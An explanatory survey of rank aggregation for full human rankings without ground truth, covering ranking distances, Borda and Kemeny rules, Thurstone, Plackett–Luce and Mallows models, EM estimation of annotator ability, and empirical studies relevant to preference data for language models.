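# Combining full human rankings without ground truth: annotator ability, problem difficulty and the quality of preference data

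## Full rankings, distances between them and consensus rules

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into one. Much of its mathematics comes from the theory of elections, where voters rank candidates. Computer scientists took it up to merge the results of competing search engines. A newer version comes from crowdsourcing, in which an organisation splits a large job among many online workers. Several workers each rank the same short list from best to worst, for example four answers that a language model gave to one question. They disagree, and nobody knows the correct order. The same pool of workers also ranks hundreds of other lists, and the organisation wants one order for each.

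A *problem* is a list of *items* to be put in order, and the people who order them are *annotators*. A *full ranking* orders all the items of a problem without ties. Most methods assume that every problem has a *true order*, which annotators reproduce with some errors. *Ground truth* is the true order as known from an outside source, such as an expert or a fact. Where there is none, the usual substitute is a *consensus ranking*, a single order calculated from the annotators' rankings.

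### What the data look like

*Rank Aggregation in Crowdsourcing for Listwise Annotations* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares full rankings of many short lists with three older kinds of annotation. In pointwise annotation, a person scores one item without seeing the others. In pairwise annotation, the person picks the better of two items. In partial listwise annotation, the person orders a few items from a much longer list. Researchers have mostly used these three kinds to reconstruct one long ranking, such as the order of documents for a search query. With full rankings, several annotators each order all the items in the same short list, and the output is a separate order for each list.

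To evaluate AI models, annotators rank several models' outputs for one prompt. Users of K-Sort Arena, the platform behind *K-Sort Eval* (2026), rank images or videos from K models at once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn high scores from a second model fitted to human preferences. For RLHF, annotators rank several answers sampled from one model. *RankArena* (2025) describes a platform whose users reorder lists of retrieved documents to produce data for the same kind of scoring model.

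Annotators may use a scoring scale differently, so one annotator's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Rankings avoid this problem because they record only the order of the items. Volkovs, Larochelle and Zemel (2012) make this point in favour of pairwise comparisons in *Learning to Rank By Aggregating Expert Preferences*, and it also holds for full rankings. However, a ranking does not record how far apart the items are, so a near tie looks the same as a huge gap in quality.

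A full ranking of R items also contains R(R−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, six for four items and ten for five, and these comparisons are always consistent with one another. Six separate votes on the pairs among four items have 64 possible outcomes, of which only 24 form an order. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. An annotator whose impressions form a cycle has to reverse at least one of them to produce a ranking, and the ranking does not show which.

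In older formats, such as a leaderboard that compares AI models two at a time, the same models appear in thousands of contests, so evidence about each one accumulates. With full rankings, an answer to a particular prompt usually appears in only one problem, where perhaps five or ten people rank it, but the same annotators work on multiple problems. Luo and colleagues therefore object to running an older method on each problem separately, because doing so discards evidence about the same annotators from other problems.

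### Three ways to measure disagreement

A distance measures how close two rankings are. Two common distances appear in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001). Here s(i) is the position of item i in one ranking and t(i) is its position in the other.

The *Kendall distance* between two rankings is the number of item pairs that they put in opposite order. For R items, it runs from 0 for identical rankings to R(R−1)/2 for a complete reversal. It is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one ranking into the other.

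The *footrule distance* adds up how many places each item has moved:

$$F(s,t)=\sum_i |s(i)-t(i)|$$

*Position-wise accuracy*, a cruder measure, is the share of positions that hold the same item as in the true order. It gives no credit for placing an item close to its true position.

These measures can disagree badly. Suppose the true order is ABCDE. The table compares four possible answers and also lists the sum of squared moves, which will matter below.

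| Ranking | Positions right (of 5) | Kendall distance | Footrule distance | Squared moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADCE | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| BCDEA | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| EBCDA | 3 | 7 | 8 | 32 |
| EDCBA | 1 | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| Random order, on average | 1 | 5 | 8 | 20 |

The annotator who wrote BCDEA misjudged one item in the true order, ABCDE. A went from first to last, and the other four each moved up a place but kept their correct order. No item is in the correct position, yet only 4 of the 10 pairs are in the wrong order. On position-wise accuracy, BCDEA scores lower than EDCBA, the exact reverse of the truth, which has C in the correct position. It also scores lower than EBCDA, which has three items in the correct position but swaps the best item with the worst. By footrule and by squared moves, BCDEA is exactly as far from the truth as a random order is on average, and by Kendall distance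 it is slightly closer.

So an annotator's accuracy score means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it. Spearman's rank correlation, which *K-Sort Eval* uses to filter user rankings by their agreement with the overall leaderboard, is a rescaled version of the squared moves, and it is exactly zero for BCDEA. Neither Kendall distance nor the footrule gives extra weight to the top of the list. A swap between first and second place adds as much to either distance as a swap between fourth and fifth, which may not suit someone who only wants the best answer.

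Dwork and colleagues cite an inequality of Diaconis and Graham: the footrule distance is always at least the Kendall distance and at most twice that distance. BCDEA reaches the upper limit, with a footrule distance of 8 and a Kendall distance of 4.

### Two consensus rules, one disagreement

*Borda count*, which dates from 1781, gives each item one point for every item ranked below it, adds up the points across all annotators and sorts the items by their totals. The *Kemeny rule* picks the order with the smallest total Kendall distance to the annotators' rankings.

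Five annotators rank three items. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Under Borda, an item earns 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for last place. A earns 6 points (3 × 2), B earns 7 (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) and C earns 2 (2 × 1), so the Borda order is B, A, C.

The Kemeny rule depends only on pairwise counts. A is above B in three of the five rankings, A is above C in three, and B is above C in all five. The total for a candidate order is the number of annotators who disagree with it on each pair, summed over the pairs. For ABC, two annotators disagree on A and B, and the same two disagree on A and C, so the total is 4. The next table gives the totals for all six orders under this distance and the other two.

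| Candidate order | Total Kendall distance | Total footrule distance | Total squared moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| BAC | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| BCA | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| ACB | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| CAB | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| CBA | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Kemeny gives ABC and Borda gives BAC. Borda puts B first, even though a majority prefers A to B, because it also counts wins over C. All five annotators put B above C, while only three put A above C. Without C, A would lead B by three points to two, so a weak third answer can reverse the order of the top two under Borda. Under Kemeny, the order of two items can also depend on a third, but only when the majority preferences form a cycle. Otherwise, as in this example, Kemeny follows the majority on every pair.

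An item that beats every other item by majority is a Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who argued that such an item should rank first. A is the Condorcet winner here. Dwork and colleagues note that no method that awards points by position can guarantee that a Condorcet winner ranks first. They also give a repair that takes little computation, called local Kemenization. It starts from any order, such as Borda's, and moves an item up past its neighbour as long as a majority prefers it to that neighbour. In BAC, A moves above B because three of the five annotators prefer it, which gives ABC.

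Pairwise majorities can also fail to produce a consensus ranking. If three annotators write ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Each submitted order has a total Kendall distance of 4 from the three rankings, the lowest possible, so the Kemeny rule ties all three.

Dwork and colleagues, who wanted to combine rankings of a huge number of web pages from a few search engines, proved that the Kemeny rule is NP-hard to compute even with only four rankings, so no known algorithm handles every long list quickly. For full rankings, the order with the smallest total footrule distance is much easier to find, because the problem reduces to matching items to positions so that the total distance is smallest. By the Diaconis–Graham inequality, the total Kendall distance of that order is at most twice the minimum. Ali and Meila, in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*,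 compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms and found that the practical difficulty depends on whether the rankings show strong consensus, weak consensus or none. Lists of four or five items are easy in any case, because a computer can try all 24 or 120 orders.

### Models of how rankings arise

A consensus rule returns an order without indicating how certain that order is, and it gives no basis for preferring one rule over another. Probability models provide both, but they require an assumption about how annotators make mistakes. The four basic models fall into two families. Three assign a score to every item, and the fourth works with whole orders.

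The oldest is due to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in 1927. Every item has an average quality μ, and an annotator's impression of the item on a given occasion is that average plus normally distributed noise. The annotator sorts the impressions. If the noise on each item has a standard deviation of 1, then

$$P(i \text{ above } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation between two items means that the better one comes out on top about 76% of the time.

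The *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952 replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which is easier to handle:

$$P(i \text{ above } j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

The odds depend only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give even odds, and a difference of 1.1 gives odds of about three to one. Volkovs and colleagues describe the two models as very similar in practice. Bradley–Terry is the standard method for public leaderboards of AI models, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) gives the same formula for arenas in which users choose between images from two anonymous models.

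The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings. The annotator picks the best item from the whole list, then the best of what is left, and so on down. Each pick falls on an item with a probability proportional to its weight w, where w is e raised to the item's score. For a ranking that puts item 1 first, item 2 second and so on,

$$P(1,2,\dots,R)=\prod_{k=1}^{R}\frac{w_k}{w_k+w_{k+1}+\dots+w_R}$$

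With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the chance of the ranking ABC is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. For two items the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Bradley–Terry can be fitted to the five annotators' full rankings by breaking each into pairs, which gives fifteen contests. The best-fitting scores put the items in the order BAC and imply that B beats A about 58% of the time, although only two of the five annotators (40%) placed B above A. When every pair has met equally often, the Bradley–Terry estimate always sorts items by number of wins, which is their Borda score. Plackett–Luce also gives BAC here, with 62% for B over A. Both models explain the data through a single strength per item, and the two annotators who put A last lower its estimated strength.

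Breaking rankings into pairs has a second drawback. The fifteen contests come from five people, and the three pairs from one ranking are not independent, but the calculation treats them as if they were, so it will tend to overstate the certainty of the result. Volkovs and colleagues list ways to keep a little more of the original ranking in the conversion, such as giving a pair more weight when the annotator placed the two items further apart.

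### The Mallows model and the Kemeny order

The *Mallows model* of 1957 does without scores. It takes a central order σ and makes every other ranking π less probable the further it lies from that centre. In the notation of Tang (2018), in *Mallows Ranking Models*, slightly adapted,

$$P(\pi)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{-\theta\, d(\pi,\sigma)}$$

Here d is a distance, usually the Kendall distance, and θ controls how tightly the rankings cluster. At θ = 0 all orders are equally likely, and when θ is large, nearly everyone reports the central order. The constant Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one.

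Each additional reversed pair multiplies the probability by the same factor, φ = e^(−θ). If φ is one half and the centre is ABC, the probabilities are 8/21 for ABC, 4/21 each for BAC and ACB, 2/21 each for BCA and CAB, and 1/21 for CBA. Plackett–Luce with weights 4, 2 and 1 gives the same probabilities for ABC, ACB, CAB and CBA, but it gives BAC 23% instead of 19% and BCA 6% instead of 10%. Under Mallows, an error at the top of the list is as likely as an error at the bottom, whereas under Plackett–Luce their relative likelihood depends on the strengths of the items.

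The formula follows from a model of pairwise judgments that goes back to Condorcet. In this model, an annotator judges every pair separately, gets each one right with probability p, and starts again whenever the judgments form a cycle. A ranking with d reversed pairs then has a probability proportional to ((1−p)/p)^d, which is the Mallows formula with φ = (1−p)/p. The factor of one half above corresponds to an annotator who judges a pair correctly two times in three.

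Now turn the model around. Given the rankings π₁, …, π_L of L annotators, which central order makes them most probable? If the annotators work independently and share the same θ, the probability of the whole set is the product

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi_l,\sigma)}}{Z(\theta)}=\frac{e^{-\theta\sum_l d(\pi_l,\sigma)}}{Z(\theta)^L}$$

The denominator does not depend on σ, because choosing another central order only relabels the items and leaves the same set of distances in the sum. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) also uses this invariance. The product is therefore largest when the total distance in the exponent is smallest. With Kendall distance, the order that minimizes this total is, by definition, the Kemeny order. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with having proposed a correct rule for the most likely ranking two centuries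 earlier.

For the five annotators and φ = ½, the likelihood of ABC is proportional to (½)⁴, that of BAC to (½)⁵ and that of BCA to (½)⁶. If all six orders were equally plausible beforehand, ABC has a probability of 55%, BAC 28% and BCA 14%. The Kemeny rule returns ABC without showing that it is only slightly more likely than not.

Young points out that the most likely order need not begin with the item most likely to be best, so Borda's rule is sometimes the better guide for someone who needs only the top item. This example illustrates the Young's point. With φ = ½, A is first in the true order with a probability of 57% and B with 42%. If the annotators are much noisier, right on a pair only about 53% of the time (φ = 0.9), ABC is still the most likely order, but B is more likely than A to be the best item, by 40% to 37%. This is because BAC and BCA are both reasonably plausible and both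 put B first. The most likely best item changes from A to B when the annotators' accuracy on a pair falls below roughly 59%.

The choice of distance matters just as much. Mallows also considered the sum of squared moves, and *Informative extended Mallows priors in the Bayesian Mallows model* (2019) uses that distance. The argument about the exponent still applies, so the most likely order is the one with the smallest total of squared moves. In the table above that is BAC, the Borda order. The Borda order always minimizes this total, because expanding the squares leaves only one term that depends on the order, and that term is smallest when the items are sorted by average position, as Borda does. Kemeny and Borda therefore both give maximum-likelihood orders, but under different assumptions about error. Kemeny's assumption is that a ranking becomes less probable as it gets more pairs wrong,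 while Borda's is that large displacements are mainly what make it improbable.

With enough annotators the difference may disappear. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* proves that the order with the smallest total footrule distance converges on the true centre as rankings accumulate, whichever member of a family of distances generated the data. That assumes a single centre, though, and five rankings are far from the limit. If ABC were the centre, BAC should turn up more often than BCA, because it is one reversal away rather than two, but in the example nobody wrote BAC and two people wrote BCA. With only five rankings that could easily be chance, but the same split among five hundred would be strong evidence that the annotators do not share a single centre.

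Tang proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is on average too high for any number of rankings, so annotators look more consistent than they are. When the centre is unknown, this happens partly because the estimated centre is by construction the order closest to the observed rankings, and the true order can only be as close or further away. The fit also assumes that annotators rank independently, an assumption that *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) makes explicit for its assessors. If several annotators share a misconception, the product counts the same error several times. Volkovs and colleagues observe that the majority is often wrong in this way. On rare and difficult search queries, for example, most engines may return poor results, and only a few specialised ones do well.

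The methods so far do not distinguish careful annotators from careless ones. A natural fix is to give each annotator a separate θ, so that the distances of careful annotators count for more, but estimating these values depends on the true orders, which are unknown.

### Estimating two unknowns at once

Expectation maximisation, or *EM*, is a general method for this kind of circular problem. Suppose someone has two coins with unknown chances of heads, picks one at random, tosses it ten times and counts 8 heads, then picks at random again, tosses ten times and counts 4. Nobody noted which coin was used. The chances would be easy to estimate if we knew which coin produced each batch, and we could guess the coins if we knew the chances. EM starts from a guess, say 0.6 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second. The expectation step uses these values to calculate the probability that each batch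 came from the first coin, which is 73% for the batch with 8 heads and 35% for the batch with 4. The maximisation step estimates the chances again, counting 73% of the first batch and 35% of the second towards the first coin and the rest towards the second. The new values are 0.67 and 0.52. Repeating the two steps moves the estimates further apart until they settle near 0.79 and 0.42. No round makes the data less probable under the estimates, but the result depends on the starting point. If both coins start at 0.5, their estimates stay identical in every round, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones.

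With rankings, the hidden record is the true order of each problem, and the unknown chances are the parameters that describe the annotators and the problems. Luo and colleagues fit their method, LAC (Listwise rank Aggregation in Crowdsourcing), this way to estimate annotator ability, problem difficulty and true orders together. A coin has only two possible identities, but a list of R items has R! = R × (R−1) × … × 1 possible orders, which is 24 for four items, 120 for five, 720 for six and 3,628,800 for ten.

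In every round, LAC's expectation step gives a probability to each possible order of the items in each problem by comparing that order with all the rankings of the problem. For 600 problems of five items, that means 72,000 probabilities per round, which a laptop can easily compute. For 600 problems of ten items, it means about 2.2 billion. Longer lists therefore need either approximations or a model that stores scores instead of orders, such as Plackett–Luce, which needs only ten weights for a list of ten.

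## Annotator ability: what it means and how agreement reveals it

Ability is one of the unknowns that EM can estimate together with the true orders. It measures how closely an annotator's rankings tend to follow the true order. Annotators depart from that order for several reasons, but most models use a single number per annotator to cover all of these reasons.

### Four kinds of error

*Random error* comes from imprecise judgment. An annotator may rank an answer above a slightly better one, but will rarely confuse an excellent answer with a terrible one. *Consistent bias* pushes every ranking in the same direction, for instance towards longer answers. *Reversed answers* come from someone who can see the correct order but submits it backwards, out of malice or after misreading the instructions. *Carelessness* means submitting an order without studying the items, for example by leaving them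 in the order they appeared on screen.

The fullest description of an annotator is a *confusion matrix*, which Dawid and Skene used in 1979 to infer the true categories of objects from several observers' reports. Each row is a correct answer, each column is a reported answer, and each cell holds the probability that the annotator gives the column's answer when the row's answer is correct. For rankings, every possible order is a category, so the matrix has too many probabilities to estimate from the lists one annotator ranks. Four items have 24 orders, which gives 24 × 23 = 552 free probabilities per annotator, and five items have 120 orders, which gives 120 × 119 = 14,280.

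The rows also need labels that mean the same thing in every problem. Item A in one problem is unrelated to item A in the next, unless A stands for something like "the answer on the left of the screen". With that labelling, the matrix can record a habit of favouring that side. A preference for long answers would still look like random error, because the labels don't indicate length.

Simpler models use a single number. Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, start from Thurstone's model and give each person l a separate standard deviation σ, or *spread*:

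$$P(l \text{ puts } i \text{ above } j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sigma_l\sqrt 2}\right)$$

If the true gap between two items is 1, an annotator with a spread of 0.5 orders them correctly about 92% of the time, while an annotator with a spread of 2 does so about 64% of the time. The noisier annotator needs a gap of 4 to reach 92%. Doubling all the gaps and all the spreads leaves every probability unchanged, so a spread is meaningful only relative to the gaps between items in the same data.

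*Unsupervised Rank Aggregation with Distance-Based Models* (Klementiev, Roth and Small, 2008) gives each annotator a separate concentration θ in the Mallows model. An annotator who orders a pair correctly two times in three has a θ of ln 2, or 0.69.

Crowd-BT, the method of Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adds a chance of flipping to the Bradley–Terry model. Annotator k agrees with the true preference with probability η and reports the opposite with probability 1 − η:

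$$P(k \text{ puts } i \text{ above } j)=\eta_k\,\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}+(1-\eta_k)\,\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

At η = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 whatever the scores, so the answers of an annotator who clicks at random have no effect on the result. At η = 0 the formula treats every answer as its opposite, so a consistently wrong annotator is as useful as a perfect one.

| Annotator | Spread σ | Concentration θ | Agreement probability η | Confusion matrix |
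|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | near 0 | large | near 1 | nearly all probability on the correct answer |
| Careless throughout | very large | 0 | 0.5 | identical rows |
| Reversed | no value fits | negative | near 0 | probability on the opposite order |
| Biased in one direction | moderate | moderate | between 0.5 and 1 | probability on particular wrong answers |

Easy pairs help to distinguish occasional carelessness from imprecise judgment. Someone who studies half of the pairs and clicks at random on the rest gets at most 75% right on average, even when one item is far better. Crowd-BT suits such lapses of attention, whereas the Thurstone model suits imprecise judgment because its error rate falls towards zero as the gap in quality between the items grows.

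A spread cannot be negative, and Klementiev and colleagues restrict θ in a way that excludes judges who rank in reverse. Chen and colleagues object that variance-based models therefore give a random clicker and a saboteur the same bad score. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) removes this problem by replacing the spread with an accuracy γ that divides the noise. A large γ means little noise, and a negative γ means that the annotator ranks in reverse. Jin, Xu and colleagues also point out that Crowd-BT does not extend easily to comparisons of more than two items. Their own model covers full rankings, but their algorithm and experiments use pairs.

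### Why agreement can reveal accuracy

Nobody can compare an annotator with an unknown true order, but anyone can compare annotators with one another. Suppose each annotator judges every pair separately, and annotator i gets a share e of the pairs wrong. Two annotators disagree on a pair when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability

$$e_i(1-e_j)+e_j(1-e_i)$$

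Averaging over the other annotators, whose mean error rate is m, gives the share of pairs on which annotator i disagrees with a typical colleague:

$$D_i=m+(1-2m)\,e_i$$

In *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery for Rank Aggregation*, Meir, Amir and colleagues derive this line from a more general theorem. They call the theorem the Anna Karenina principle, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, because good annotators are all alike and each bad one is bad in their own way. The table shows the expected disagreement for three annotators in four groups.

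| Mean error rate of the group | Annotator with 10% errors | Annotator with 30% errors | Random clicker (50% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 38% | 50% |
| 40% | 42% | 46% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 50% |

The best annotator and the random clicker differ by 24 percentage points in how often they agree with colleagues when the group has 20% errors, but by only 8 points when it has 40% errors. Seeing the smaller difference equally clearly takes roughly nine times as many comparisons. At 50% errors, agreement doesn't reveal anyone's ability, and above 50% the best annotator disagrees with colleagues the most.

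The argument rests on three premises: a true order exists, annotators' errors are independent given that order, and the group does better than chance.

First, there may be no single true order, because annotators can value different things. Suppose six annotators rank three answers. Four care about accuracy and write ABC, while two care about tone and write CBA. The average Kendall distance to the other five annotators is 1.2 for each of the four and 2.4 for each of the two. A person ranking at random would average 1.5, so the two look worse than random, although nobody made a mistake by their own standard. If tastes differ in this way, the model's ability score measures closeness to the larger group.

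Independence means that one annotator's mistake does not make the same mistake more likely in another. Good annotators still agree often, because they are all close to the same order. Suppose the true order is ABC, and two careful annotators report it. Three others write CAB because they all believe an invented statistic in answer C. Their average distance from the other annotators is 1.0, against 1.5 for the careful pair, so the mistaken annotators appear more able. Meir and colleagues acknowledge that a group whose members submit similar answers can raise its own weight in this way. A longer version of the work, *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (Meir, Amir and colleagues, 2019), notes that methods that analyse the covariance between annotators sometimes find such cartels.

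Even without collusion, shared biases limit how well agreement measures ability. Suppose the truth is again ABC and nearly everyone writes ACB. Of the two remaining annotators, one writes BAC, which gets one pair wrong, and the other writes CBA, which gets all three wrong. Both rankings are at distance 2 from ACB, so the two annotators agree equally with the crowd. Meir and colleagues use this case to show that their general guarantee for rankings is the best possible. If annotators may share biases, then given enough data, average distance is certain only to separate annotators with a below-average error rate from those with more than three times the average.

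The formula depends on the average error rate, although the premise about chance is often stated as "most annotators are better than random". Suppose three annotators get 45% of pairs wrong and two others report every pair in reverse. Most of the group beats chance, but the mean error rate is 67%. Each of the three disagrees with the others on 52% of pairs on average, while each reverser disagrees on only 41%, because the two reversers always agree with each other. Agreement can also identify the good annotators when most of the group is no better than chance. If one annotator in five has 10% errors and the rest click at random, the average error rate is 42%, which is low enough for agreement to work.

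Chen and colleagues tested this premise in a simulation. They created 100 items and 100 annotators, drew 400 pairs of items and had ten annotators judge each pair. They started Crowd-BT either with every annotator treated as perfect or with a rough estimate of each annotator's η from five pairs with known answers. The table shows the share of all pairs that each method put in the correct order.

| Average η | Bradley–Terry, equal annotators | Crowd-BT, everyone perfect at the start | Crowd-BT, five known pairs |
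|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

In the last row, the two Crowd-BT results add up to exactly 100% because the algorithm found the same order in both cases but reversed it in one. This can happen because changing the sign of every score and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the probability of every answer under Crowd-BT the same. The comparisons alone are therefore not enough to tell a good crowd from a reversed one, and either an assumption about the crowd or a few known answers must settle the direction. When the average η is 0.5, the assumption in theory gives no information about the direction. The good result in the table is probably partly due to a sample that leaned slightly the right way, as the 54.2% for plain Bradley–Terry suggests.

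### From ability to weights

The earlier derivation of the Kemeny rule from the Mallows model still works when every annotator has a separate concentration. The constants Z(θ) still do not depend on the true order σ, but each distance in the exponent is now multiplied by that annotator's θ. The most likely order is therefore the one with the smallest weighted total distance

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\theta_l\, d(\pi_l,\sigma)$$

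This is the *weighted Kemeny rule*, and each annotator's weight is their concentration. In terms of the error rate e on a pair, the weight is

$$\theta=\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

An annotator who is wrong 10% of the time has a weight of 2.2, one who is wrong 40% of the time has a weight of 0.4, and one who clicks at random has a weight of 0. Meir and colleagues prove that the same weights give the most likely order when annotators judge each pair independently and their error rates are known.

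In the earlier example, three annotators ranked ABC and two ranked BCA. If each of the three has a weight of 1 and each of the two has a weight of w, the weighted totals are 4w for ABC, 3 + 2w for BAC and 6 for BCA. ABC has the smallest total when w is below 1.5, and BCA has the smallest when w is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, all three orders tie at 6. BAC, the Borda order under equal weights, never wins outright.

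A small difference in ability is enough for the two annotators to outweigh the three. If the three judge a pair correctly 67% of the time, the two need to be right only 74% of the time. If the two are right 80% of the time, each of them has twice the weight of each of the three, and the probabilities are 57% for BCA, 28% for BAC and 14% for ABC. These are nearly the percentages from the unweighted example, with ABC and BCA swapped.

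The evidence for such weights has to come from other problems. A model fitted to this problem alone would give the higher weights to the three who wrote ABC, because they agree perfectly with one another. The estimates can favour the two dissenters here only if those two agreed better with their colleagues on other lists. Fitting to this problem alone would also make θ infinite for anyone who matches the inferred order exactly. *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) keeps the estimates finite with a prior distribution on each grader's reliability, which pulls extreme values towards the middle.

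Meir and colleagues propose a shortcut that needs no EM. Their algorithm, P-TD, calculates each annotator's average distance from the others and subtracts half of the group's average distance to estimate the annotator's error rate. It then converts that rate into the weight above and passes the weights to any voting rule. They illustrate average distance with five rankings drawn from Mallows models around the true order abcde. The last column applies P-TD to these rankings.

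| Ranking | φ of the annotator | Pairs wrong (of 10) | Average distance from the others | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bacde | 0.35 | 1 | 2.5 | 12% |
| abced | 0.40 | 1 | 2.5 | 12% |
| abdce | 0.40 | 1 | 2.0 | 7% |
| adbce | 0.50 | 2 | 2.75 | 14.5% |
| baedc | 0.75 | 4 | 3.25 | 19.5% |

The worst annotator has the highest estimate, but that estimate, 19.5%, is about half the actual 40%. Subtraction alone ignores the slope 1 − 2m, which compresses differences between annotators. One list of five items is also very little data.

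### How well inferred ability matches real ability

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test, using tasks that had a known answer. They collected 23 datasets in four experiments with undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, who took part for course credit. In the first experiment, 26 people arranged cards naming 44 US presidents in chronological order. In the second, 78 people each completed 17 tasks with ten items, such as ordering cities by population, films by release date, rivers by length, materials by hardness and the Ten Commandments by position. The third repeated some of these tasks with up to 70 people and added predictions about the 32 teams of the National Football League (NFL) and the 21 contestants of the television show *Survivor: Nicaragua*. In the fourth, up to 148 people predicted the order of basketball teams in the two conferences of the National Basketball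 Association. Every participant ranked every item in a task, without a time limit.

The researchers fitted the Thurstone model, with one spread per person, to each dataset separately, without using the correct answers. They correlated each person's inferred expertise with the Kendall distance between that person's ranking and the truth. Many correlations for the general-knowledge tasks were above 0.90, and the lowest was 0.47, for the hardness of materials. Three of the four prediction tasks had correlations around 0.85, and the fourth, *Survivor*, had 0.48.

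Participants did poorly on the hardness task, which fits the argument that agreement reveals less about ability when the group knows little. But individuals generally did not do much better than chance on the four prediction tasks either, and three of those tasks still had high correlations. Average performance alone therefore does not explain which tasks had high correlations.

To illustrate why the method works, Lee and colleagues mapped participants in the film task so that people with similar rankings lay close together, and one large cluster appeared. Ten films can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so a group that large is unlikely to have reached nearly the same order by chance, and the model treats their agreement as a sign of knowledge. The map also hinted at a smaller cluster with a different order, possibly a shared misconception.

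The gain in the consensus ranking was much less clear. Both the Thurstone model and Borda count, which weights everyone equally, typically beat 80% or 90% of the participants. The Thurstone ranking was usually somewhat better, and it beat every participant in the NFL task. But the two methods performed similarly in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues call the evidence for an advantage over Borda "far from definitive". With dozens of people per list, individual errors largely cancel out even with equal weights. When people rank AI answers, by contrast, each list has only a few annotators, and most of the evidence about a person comes from other lists.

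Klementiev and colleagues worked with several lists ranked by the same judges. Their version of EM samples plausible true orders by repeatedly swapping two items. It then sets each judge's θ so that the model's predicted average distance equals the judge's average distance from the sampled orders. In a simulation, ten judges each ranked 30 items ten times. Two judges had about 4% of pairs wrong by the Mallows formula, seven had about 41% wrong and one ranked at random. The learned model did nearly as well as when the same procedure was given the true order. Replacing the sampling step with a weighted Borda count made learning faster but less accurate.

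They also collected the top 100 results of four commercial search engines for 50 queries, each with one clearly best document. An engine scores 1 on a query if the best document is on its first page of ten results, one half if it is on the second, and so on. The quality score in the table is the engine's average over the queries. The table omits the minus sign that their notation gives to θ.

| Search engine | Inferred θ | Actual quality score |
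|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.78 |

The model gave no weight to the worst engine, and the combined ranking scored 0.92, better than any engine alone. But the model put the best two engines in the wrong order, and four engines are too few to show how precise its estimates are. In another test, Klementiev and colleagues took 38 systems from a document-retrieval competition and replaced more and more of them with random rankers. As the number of random rankers grew, so did their method's advantage over a standard rule that weights all systems equally.

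### When weighting changes the result

Raman and Joachims studied students who graded one another's projects in a university class of about 170. In total, 148 students wrote 996 reviews of 42 posters, nearly seven each, and 153 students wrote 586 reviews of 44 final reports, about four each. The students gave marks out of ten, and the researchers kept only the order, including ties. They scored the resulting rankings by the percentage of pairs in the wrong order according to the staff's grades. A random ranking would score 50%.

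Most methods, including a plain average of the marks, had an error between 20% and 30%. Grading by a single teaching assistant per project had an error of about 22% on both sets, even though the final staff grades drew on the assistants' grades. The difference between assistants was much larger, at 47.5% for posters and 34% for reports, so the staff grades are themselves an uncertain standard for measuring error.

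To test reliability estimates, Raman and Joachims added ten artificial "lazy" graders whose marks were random but had the same average and variation as everyone else's. They then counted how many of the ten were among the 20 graders with the lowest estimated reliability. About one in eight would be there by chance. The Mallows variants placed all ten in this group for the posters and 70–80% for the reports, where each grader had ranked fewer projects. Estimating a consensus first and then measuring each grader's distance from it worked less well for almost all methods.

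However, even with 50 or 100 lazy graders, the error in the grades in most cases changed little compared with its normal variation. With more than ten reviews per project, random rankings mostly cancel out. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) similarly found, in artificial data, that estimating reliability improved the result only when a large share of the reviewers graded at random. Reliability estimates can still be used to reward careful grading, which Raman and Joachims consider more important than correcting the final grades.

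Chen and colleagues found that Crowd-BT gave a small gain on real comparisons. They asked 624 online workers which of two text passages was harder to read and collected 12,728 answers about 491 documents with known reading levels. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the correct order, against 68.2% for Bradley–Terry with equal annotators and 68.6% for a model with a variance per annotator. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of the workers were perfect, so there was little to correct. The estimates helped more when Chen and colleagues used them to choose which worker to ask about which pair next. This procedure needed about 400 comparisons to reach 90% of the best accuracy, while random selection needed 2,150.

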